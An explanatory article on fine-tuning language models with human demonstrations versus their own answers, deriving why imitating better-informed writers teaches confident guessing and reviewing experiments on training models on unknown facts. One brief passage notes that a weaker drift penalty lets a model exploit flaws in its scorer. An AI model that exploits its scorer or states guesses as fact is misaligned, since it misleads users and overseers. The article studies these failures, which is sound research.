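# Fine-tuning language models on their own responses or on human-written answers beyond their knowledge

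## Two sources of fine-tuning data, and what it means for a model to know something

After a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, fine-tuning trains it further for a particular use, such as answering questions. The answers for this training can come from people or from the model itself, and the choice matters most where the person knows something the model does not. "Where is Benedict located?" is a question from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions built from the database Wikidata. The reference answer is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S this question many times. Its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County. If a person writes "Hubbard County" and a developer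 trains the model to reproduce it, the training text is true, but nothing in the model's earlier answers suggests it had any basis for producing that text. If the developer had collected the model's own answers instead, all of them would have been wrong, and a fact checker would have left nothing to train on.

### How training changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the corpus. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions, as Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

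Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective and changes the text. The model now trains on prompts paired with answers. An answer that a person or a stronger model wrote for it to reproduce is a demonstration. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model with parameters $\theta$. If the model gives "Hubbard County" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 (with natural logarithms); at 0.5 it is 0.7. The formula has no term for why the probability was low. An unfamiliar phrasing of a familiar fact and a fact absent from the model both produce a high loss, and training pushes both up. SFT on demonstrations is a case of behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by copying recorded actions.

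Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies prompts without answers. The model generates its own, and a scorer rates them: a person, a reward model trained on people's preferences, a fact checker or an answer key. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where the advantage $A$ is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. They point to two departures from SFT: the text comes from the model's own distribution, and poor answers carry a negative weight that lowers their probability. For the Benedict question this loss does nothing at all. If every sampled answer scores zero, every advantage is zero too.

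In RL, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions; here, it is the model itself. Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current model and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else, including an older version of the same model. A sample therefore becomes off-policy as training changes the model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that differ in how recently the model generated its training data. In Self-SFT, the starting model writes all the answers once, and only the correct ones are kept. Another variant generates a new set at the start of each pass through the training prompts, and RL generates new samples at every step.

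### KL divergence in both directions

Much of the later discussion turns on how far training moves a model, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The average runs over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, so the order matters. Take a question with two acceptable answers, "Hubbard County" and "Minnesota". Human writers ($P$) use each half of the time. The model ($Q$) writes the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. Then

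- $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.99 \ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.5) \approx 0.64$

If the model never writes "Minnesota", the first number becomes infinite, while the second rises only to 0.69. The forward direction, which puts the target distribution first, heavily penalises a model for leaving out something the target contains. The reverse direction penalises omissions much less, but it does penalise the model for writing things that are rare in the target.

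Chen and colleagues show that SFT minimises the forward divergence from the distribution of the training answers, since its loss equals that divergence plus a constant. RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$ minimises the reverse divergence to a different target:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the score and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This target is the starting model with its good answers weighted up. With a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is about 22,000. A correct answer that began at 1% then takes more than 99% of the target, and one that began at one in a million takes about 2%. An answer that began at zero stays there. Demonstrations have no such limit, because the writer can put probability on any text whatever.

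### Three differences that usually travel together

Replacing human answers with the model's own tends to change three things at once: who wrote the text, whether it contains information the model lacks, and whether it came from the current model. Each of these can also vary separately.

| Training answer | Writer | Can it supply facts the model lacks? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's answer to a question the model already gets right | Person | No | No |
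| A person's answer to the Benedict question | Person | Yes | No |
| A stronger model's answer | Another model | Yes | No |
| A stored answer from an earlier version of the model | Earlier version | Rarely | No |
| An answer the model writes with a reference document in its prompt | Current model | Yes | Not for the bare prompt |
| A fresh answer to the bare prompt | Current model | Only by a lucky guess | Yes |

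A stronger model's answers are the case most likely to mislead, because no human writes them. Goldberg, writing when developers were training public base models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, argued that this has the same problem as training on human answers, because the two models probably know different facts. The student may learn to make things up, and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

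Experiments differ in which of the three they isolate. Gekhman and colleagues keep the source and format of the answers fixed and change only the share of facts the model lacks. Chen and colleagues compare training on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with training on correct answers from the starting model and with RL. The first two conditions differ in which model wrote the answers and possibly in the information the answers contain. RL uses fresher samples than the second condition but also adds the negative weights, so comparing these two conditions alone cannot show which change matters.

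### From demonstrations to selected samples

OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the early pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. First, labelers wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then compared model outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, OpenAI used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to optimise the fine-tuned model against that reward model.

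The models that OpenAI deployed to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method", according to a footnote in its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). According to the company's later index of models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by SFT on human demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME. Only text-davinci-003 used PPO. Many outside researchers had assumed otherwise, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* acknowledges. A comment there quotes Jan Leike, an author of the OpenAI announcement, saying that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". The samples were therefore off-policy, even though models had written them.

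Goldberg suggested a further step in 2023: let the model write its own response, and have a second model check whether it means the same as the human one. The model is then graded against the human answer and never has to copy it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the main recipes from InstructGPT through Tülu 3, which added RL against automatically checkable answers, and DeepSeek R1, which scaled that up for reasoning. More recent recipes include on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies the training signal. SFT remains the first stage, mostly to teach format and basic instruction-following. People still write demonstrations, but much of their influence now comes through ratings and checks of model-written text.

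### Measuring what a model knows

Researchers need a test of a model's knowledge before they can say that an answer goes beyond it. The common approach is to ask the model each question many times and count the correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S each question using 10 different prompts, each containing four random worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million overall. Their scheme, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts the questions into four classes.

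| Class | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right under every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
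| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares vary widely by topic. About 5% of the training questions asking which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born.

There is no independent record of what a model knows, so the evidence for the classes is indirect. Even the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly, as expected if the label is mostly right. With fewer than 10 prompts, more questions that the model could answer were labeled Unknown. Scoring by exact match also introduces some error. Of 100 answers that did not match the reference text exactly, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference.

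### Missing facts and failures of recall

"Unknown" in this scheme means that a model did not produce the answer under direct questioning. It may still hold the fact in some form. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of a set of bare questions: two ask for the fact in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. The combinations give five profiles:

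- encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact
- recall failure: it encodes the fact but cannot answer, even with written reasoning
- direct recall: it encodes the fact and answers without reasoning
- recall with thinking: it encodes the fact but needs reasoning to answer
- inference without encoding: it fails the encoding test but answers with reasoning

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of those they did not encode. The gap between encoding and recall was larger for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared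 with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

Reasoning can also help with questions that need no deduction, though it is less obvious why. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and counted how often at least one of up to 100 answers was right. For Qwen3-32B on one hard question set, reasoning nearly doubled that figure at some sample counts. Part of the gain does not depend on what the reasoning says. When Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-answer accuracy on that set rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model writes down while reasoning, which make the right answer more likely. When those facts are false, the final answer is more often false too.

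In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), giving the model the first token of the answer corrected about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also correct, but only 27–34% of the others. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that RL teaches models to reason their way to stored facts better than they do by default.

These results suggest that a model may still store a fact labeled "Unknown", though perhaps this is less likely in the small models common in fine-tuning experiments. In the Gemma3 family, Calderon and colleagues found encoding failures for 85% of facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Those facts come from Wikipedia, which pretraining data covers unusually well, so the failure rates may be higher for other facts. A small model may well lack the Benedict fact, whereas training a large one on "Hubbard County" might only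 make a stored fact easier to recall. The SFT loss would look the same in both cases.

### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different effects of fine-tuning. One is learned guessing, a habit of answering confidently where the model has no knowledge. A model trained on the Benedict answer might name a plausible county when asked about another obscure town. Following a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, Goldberg argues that copying answers the model could not have known teaches this habit. The other is factual forgetting, in which the model gives wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that a fictional city, Bergadena, is in Greece and then gives wrong answers about real cities such as Milan.

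Guessing and forgetting need separate tests. The test for guessing measures how often the model answers, instead of abstaining, when asked questions it could never answer. Models do some of this before fine-tuning, as the "Louisiana" example shows, so the test needs a baseline. The test for forgetting uses questions the model used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models lost accuracy on facts they had known, and attributed this forgetting to a learned habit of producing ungrounded answers. Kaplan and colleagues dispute that explanation and argue that new facts interfere with the stored representations of similar ones.

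Kaplan and colleagues allow that forgetting may be a failure of recall, in which fine-tuning makes a fact harder to retrieve without erasing it. Asking the failed questions again with reasoning turned on would help distinguish these facts from erased ones, since reasoning recovers encoded facts far more often than absent ones.

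## Why copying a better-informed writer can teach a model to guess

The claim that demonstrations teach guessing started as an argument about the training loss, and versions of it were circulating by 2021. The best known comes from a lecture Schulman gave at Berkeley in 2023, which the technology site The Decoder summarised and Goldberg wrote out at greater length. The core of the argument is fairly simple mathematics, but whether real models behave as it predicts also depends on the assumptions behind the mathematics.

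Schulman pictured a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts. In this picture, fine-tuning trains the model to use a function that reads from the graph and produces answers. Suppose a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to look facts up and report them. Another demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the graph doesn't contain that title, the model can't look it up and learns to name a film anyway.

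Goldberg's version rests on five premises:

1. The user wants a fact that the model must supply itself. The argument leaves out requests to summarise or translate a given text, where writer and model see the same source, and requests for fiction.
2. Some demonstrations contain facts the model lacks. The writer cannot avoid this, because the writer doesn't know what the model knows.
3. Training raises the probability of the writer's answer whether or not the model has the fact.
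4. The model generalises from the demonstrations and does not merely store each question with its answer.
5. From the answers it had no basis for, it generalises the habit of producing a specific answer without a basis.

Goldberg grants that it would be harmless for the model to only memorise the demonstrations. But such a model would be of little use, since users will mostly ask questions that appear in no demonstration. The developer therefore wants the model to generalise, and in doing so it also learns to make things up.

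### A game with a hidden fact

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a related problem in causal terms, using a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert learns which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trains on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records omit what the expert knew. They show the expert opening each box half the time and finding a prize every time. The best prediction is therefore a 50% chance that the expert opens either box, and a 100% chance that the opened box holds the prize.

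These predictions are correct when the expert chooses the box. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. In the training data, the choice of a box was always good evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to treat its own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which doesn't change the probability it assigns to each box.

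They also simulated a longer game with five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who chose the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In two of the three published runs, a model that treated its own past choices as the expert's kept returning to a bad lever. When the model treated those choices as interventions, it found the best lever within 20 rounds in all three.

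A language model is in a similar position once it has written part of an answer. If it has guessed a county for Benedict, it is now continuing a text that, in the training data, only an informed writer would have produced. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the model may well answer yes, because the writers of the demonstrations were sure. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the prompt reveals most of what the writer knew, and large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information.

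### The best imitator averages over what it cannot see

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result. They study a teacher model that sees a solution hidden from the student, but the proof works for any writer. It uses these symbols:

- $z$ is everything the model can see when it chooses the next token: the prompt and the answer so far. $Z$ is the same thing treated as a random variable.
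- $R$ is the information the writer has and the model lacks, such as the county that contains Benedict. Given $z$, it takes the value $r$ with probability $P(r \mid z)$.
- $A$ is what the writer produces next.
- $q(a \mid z, r)$ is the probability that a writer who sees both $z$ and $r$ produces $a$.
- $p(a \mid z)$ is the model's probability for $a$, which cannot depend on $r$.

Training looks for the $p$ that minimises the forward KL divergence from the writer, averaged over the hidden information:

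$$\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid z, R) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid z))\big].$$

The SFT loss equals this quantity plus the writer's own entropy, which the model cannot change. Now let $\bar q(a) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}[q(a \mid z, R)]$ be the writer's behaviour averaged over $R$. Expanding the divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\Big[\sum_a q(a \mid z, R) \log q(a \mid z, R)\Big] - \sum_a \bar q(a) \log p(a \mid z).$$

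Only the second part can change during training. It equals the entropy of $\bar q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$, and that divergence is zero only when $p = \bar q$. The best imitator is therefore the average:

$$p^*(a \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}[q(a \mid z, R)].$$

At $p^*$, the objective equals $\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q)]$, which is the conditional mutual information $I(A; R \mid Z = z)$. This measures how much the hidden information $R$ would reduce uncertainty about the writer's next words for someone who already has $z$. It is zero only if the writer's words do not depend on $R$. Otherwise, the model can reduce the loss further only by acquiring $R$.

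Benedict's location is fixed, so the probability that it is in a given county reflects the model's lack of information. Among all the towns that the model cannot distinguish from Benedict, some share is in each county, and the model learns those shares. Hossain and colleagues note a similar limit on their own setting. Each maths problem has one reference solution, so a capable enough student could work out some of what the teacher sees. The result applies to whatever the student cannot recover.

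### Why the confident tone survives

The average does not look like a hedge. To see why, split the writer's answer into its wording $W$ ("It is in ... County") and its content $C$ (the name). A writer who knows every answer uses the same confident wording whatever the fact turns out to be, so $q(w \mid z, R) = q(w \mid z)$. The best imitator then becomes

$$p^*(w, c \mid z) = q(w \mid z)\;\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(c \mid z, w, R)\big].$$

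The model copies the wording exactly and averages only the name. The remaining loss comes entirely from the name, because $I(A; R \mid Z) = I(W; R \mid Z) + I(C; R \mid Z, W)$ and the wording term, $I(W; R \mid Z)$, is zero.

Suppose the model considers twenty counties equally likely. A writer who knows the county never writes "I don't know", so averaging over the twenty possibilities gives that answer no chance and gives each county a one-in-twenty chance of being stated without hedging. If a model began by putting half of its probability on "I don't know", training would discourage this caution, because it would halve the probability of every demonstration and add $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss on each one.

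Sampling from the average is equivalent to drawing a value of the hidden fact at random and then answering exactly as a writer who had seen that value would, which is why the result reads like knowledge. Ortega and colleagues point out this equivalence for actions in general. Hossain and colleagues also prove that the average has at least as much entropy as the writer's own distributions have on average. The model's probabilities therefore reflect its uncertainty, but a single sampled answer does not.

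### A hundred questions

Suppose a model is trained to imitate a writer who answers 100 questions correctly and always states the answer as a fact. The model knows 60 of the answers. For each of the other 40, it has narrowed the answer down to twenty equally likely possibilities. It imitates the writer best by answering all 100 questions, which means guessing on those 40. On average, it guesses 2 of them correctly, so it gets 62 answers right and 38 wrong. Another model with the same knowledge might answer the 60 and abstain on the rest.

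| | Imitator | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 60 |
| Wrong, stated as fact | 38 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 62 | 60 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | 24 | 60 |
| Score with 9 points off per error | −280 | 60 |

The imitator's token probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Answers it gives with probability 1 are always right, and answers it gives with probability 0.05 are right 5% of the time. But a user who sees only the text gets 100 equally confident statements, 62 of them true, and can't tell which. The result of behaviour cloning is sometimes described as calibrated and sometimes as miscalibrated. Both descriptions can be right, because the first refers to the token probabilities and the second to how confident the text sounds.

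A developer with access to the probabilities could turn the imitator into the abstaining model by substituting "I don't know" for any answer whose probability is below 0.5. This works less well outside simple examples. A model that knows a fact may spread its probability over several phrasings, so a low probability for one answer does not always mean the model lacks the fact. Real fine-tuning may also miss the optimum. Repeated passes over a small set of demonstrations can push their probabilities towards 1, which may worsen calibration.

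The imitator has a far lower training loss than the abstaining model. Its remaining loss averages $0.4 \times \ln 20 \approx 1.2$ per question, whereas the abstaining model's loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the writer's answers to the 40 questions. The imitator also has a higher expected score on ordinary tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing can only help on any test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points per error. With confidence $c$, answering then has an expected score of $c - (1-c)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $c > t$. In the example, a deduction of just over 1/19 of a point per error is enough to give the 5% guesses a negative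 expected score.

### A writer who knows less than the model

The same result predicts the opposite mistake when the writer knows less than the model. Suppose the model knows all 100 answers, and the writer knows 60 and writes "I don't know" for the rest. The model learns to decline those 40 questions if it can predict which ones they are, and otherwise it declines each question 40% of the time. Claiming less than it knows is generally less dangerous than inventing answers, but it wastes the model's knowledge and may lead evaluators to underestimate its abilities. Similarly, a model that copies a writer who looks things up may collect information it does not need and then give the writer's less informed answer anyway.

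Most writers know more than the model about some things and less about others. Suppose the writer and the model each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and their gaps are independent. They both know 36 of the answers, and each knows 24 that the other does not. A model that perfectly copies the writer's abstentions will decline 40 questions, which is the number it should decline. But it could have answered 24 of those, and it will guess on 24 others and get about 23 of them wrong. Adding some honest "I don't know" answers to the demonstrations therefore gives the model a plausible rate of abstention without teaching it which questions to decline.

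Goldberg describes how a developer might run into this problem. It is easy to train a model to decline a whole category of questions, such as those about people, but this is a weak substitute for declining when the model doesn't know the answer. Declining questions that a person finds obscure is probably a weak substitute too.

### When the gap is in computing power

A model may be unable to do what the writer does even when it sees everything the writer sees. Suppose an assistant can use a calculator for a small penalty, and its demonstrations are written by a person who multiplies three-digit numbers mentally. The prompt contains the digits, so no information is missing and $I(A; R \mid Z)$ is in principle zero. But a model that can't multiply them without the calculator is in much the same position as one that lacks a fact. It copies the habit of not using the calculator and fills in plausible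 digits. Demonstrations from someone poor at arithmetic would instead teach a model to use the calculator when it didn't need to.

The mathematics doesn't cover this case because it allows $p$ to be any function of $z$, including functions the model cannot compute. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a request to decrypt a message. The ciphertext may completely determine the answer, but no practical computation can recover it from the ciphertext alone, and "I don't know" is a valid reply. They also tried a much easier task, asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one.

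The letter-counting example also suggests that the form of a demonstration matters. A demonstration that gives only "1" may require a step the model cannot perform, and so teach it to produce a likely-looking number. A demonstration that spells out the word breaks the task into steps that the model can probably perform. Adding steps usually doesn't help when the model is missing a fact, because it cannot work out an answer like "Hubbard County" from easier steps.

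### Could the model simply store the fact?

Some readers objected in the comments on Goldberg's essay that Schulman's picture seems to assume that fine-tuning leaves the graph of facts unchanged and affects only how the model reads from it. One reader thought this might hold if training were confined to the last few layers. But if training updates every weight, it can add "Solo" to the graph, and the model will be right the next time someone asks. Another reader wondered why even last-layer training should leave the stored knowledge unchanged.

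Models can store new facts this way. Kaplan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning taught a small model about 95% of the new facts in its training set, but lowered its accuracy on other facts it had learned earlier by about 15 percentage points. The objection therefore holds only for the questions in the training set. A model that has stored the location of Benedict still lacks the locations of thousands of other small towns, and the averaging result still applies to those.

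Whether the habit spreads to those other towns is an empirical question. Schulman thought that, at least for simple questions, models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer. If a model has such an internal signal, demonstrations with unknown facts train it to answer even when the signal is low. Removing those demonstrations would end that training, but the remaining data would not show the model what to do when the signal is low. It might then do what it did before fine-tuning, which was often to guess. The argument gives a reason to expect training on unknown facts to cause more guessing than training on known ones. It does not establish the size of the difference or imply that filtering the data will make the model abstain.

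Kaplan and colleagues' evidence against the behaviour-cloning account concerns forgetting. Their test used questions that the model could originally answer, so it doesn't show whether behaviour cloning teaches a model to guess about facts it doesn't know. Another commenter objected that OpenAI's own InstructGPT results seemed to show that fine-tuning on demonstrations reduced hallucination.

### Pretraining has the same problem

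The derivation also applies to pretraining, which minimises the same loss on text by millions of people, most of whom knew things the model cannot infer from the preceding words. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a legal brief. A lawyer would never write in a brief that they don't know the relevant case law, so a model that does not know the precedents imitates a lawyer most closely by inventing some.

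Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the corpus contains none. They compare generating text with an easier task: deciding whether a given statement is valid, when half of the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

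$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid" task, $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. For birthdays the fraction is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. Training also tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling them would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense, because it no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

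Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once estimates the total probability of facts never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

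This weakens another objection from Goldberg's readers, that full fine-tuning is essentially more pretraining and that pretraining does not teach models to lie. By this account, pretraining does teach models to guess, and demonstrations continue that training. Fine-tuning may still make a difference. Pretraining text includes forum posts from people who don't know the answer and questions that nobody answers, and a base model reproduces some of that variety. Demonstrations from well-informed writers replace it with direct, confident answers. Fine-tuning is also when developers could teach the model to abstain, but these demonstrations teach it to answer instead.

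### Stronger models as writers, and the case for a scorer

The writer in the derivation can be another language model, because $R$ covers anything the writer knows and the model being trained does not. Schulman applied the argument to training methods like Alpaca's, which train a smaller model on the outputs of an OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, he predicted that such a model would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often. A stronger writer may make the problem worse, since it can answer more questions that the smaller model cannot.

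Goldberg considered two other reasons to prefer reinforcement learning to demonstrations. One is that a question has many good answers, and copying penalises the model for any phrasing but the writer's. Goldberg found this unconvincing because supervised training works well in practice. The other, from learning theory, is that a teacher who shows only correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out, but a learner who proposes answers and is told which are wrong is harder to mislead. Goldberg thought this was part of the reason, but gave more weight to the problem of unknown facts.

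A scorer addresses that problem because it can check the model's answers without information about which facts the model has learned. Recalled answers will usually pass and invented ones will usually fail, so over many questions the model scores better by relying on what it has learned. Some guesses will be correct by luck and reinforce the habit of guessing for a while, but Goldberg expected the failures to outweigh them. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, so the argument would also apply to sampling several answers and fine-tuning on those that pass a check.

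A scorer that gives zero for both errors and abstentions leaves an incentive to guess. Goldberg therefore suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for an error. *TruthRL* (2026) uses a reward of this type. The levels are hard to set well, and too harsh a penalty may make the model say "I don't know" far too often.

A scorer can only reward answers that the model produces, so it cannot reward abstention if the model never abstains. In RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the target probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, an error scores −1, and $\beta = 0.1$. On one of the 40 unknown questions, the model cannot tell the twenty guesses apart, so each has an average score of $0.05 - 0.95 = -0.9$ and a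 weight of about 0.00012, while abstaining has a weight of 1. Abstention makes up about 99% of the target if the model initially abstained 1% of the time, but less than 1% if it initially abstained one time in a million.

Both Schulman and Goldberg therefore propose combining the two kinds of training. Demonstrations can show the model how to express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and a scorer can then teach it when to do so. A penalty for drifting makes the second step harder because it discourages useful changes in when the model hedges as much as any other change. But a weaker penalty gives the model more room to exploit flaws in the scorer.

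Schulman also said that the reward models of the time fell short of what the argument requires. OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but gave little indication of how much better or more accurate that answer was. Long answers mix true and false statements, sometimes with a single error in a hundred lines of code. The people comparing answers sometimes lacked the information to check them, and tended to approve of what sounded convincing. Someone who has never heard of Benedict may well prefer a confident answer that names the wrong county to "I don't know", and a reward model trained on that preference would teach the language model to guess.

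## Experiments that train models on facts they do not know

The size of the effect has to be measured by experiment, and most of the experiments build on one that Gekhman and colleagues ran with PaLM 2-S. They kept the training set at 6,142 short questions of 12 kinds, such as where a person was born or where a company started, and varied the share that their sampling test classed as Unknown. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it reproduced every training answer. The training and test questions had no subjects or answers in common, so at test time the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

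### The cost of learning an unknown fact

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose, however long training lasted. The drop could have come from having fewer known facts, because the training sets were a fixed size and more Unknown questions left room for fewer known ones. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown questions from each set and trained on the rest. With short training, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with the Unknown questions did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown questions.

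The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Early stopping is therefore an easy way to avoid teaching the model most of the unknown facts, though it may work less well for a training set that mixes many tasks with different best stopping points.

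Gekhman and colleagues recorded accuracy after every epoch for all the training sets and fitted a straight-line relationship:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and accuracy is in percent. The line explains 86% of the variation. In a training set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

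The difference was only four points partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown, and almost no model could answer those. The damage is easier to see on facts the model knew well. When every training example was Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

The model also got worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where obscure places are located made it worse at naming who founded a company. The harm per unknown fact was smaller on these questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Because the harm extended to these questions, Gekhman and colleagues attributed the errors to a learned habit. But they tested only one model, and they note that their method can't distinguish facts the model has forgotten from facts it still holds but fails to use.

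### Training on facts the model half knows

Training on unknown facts may do harm, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the safest training set contains only facts the model knows well. They trained on one class of fact at a time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, 50 epochs |
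|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
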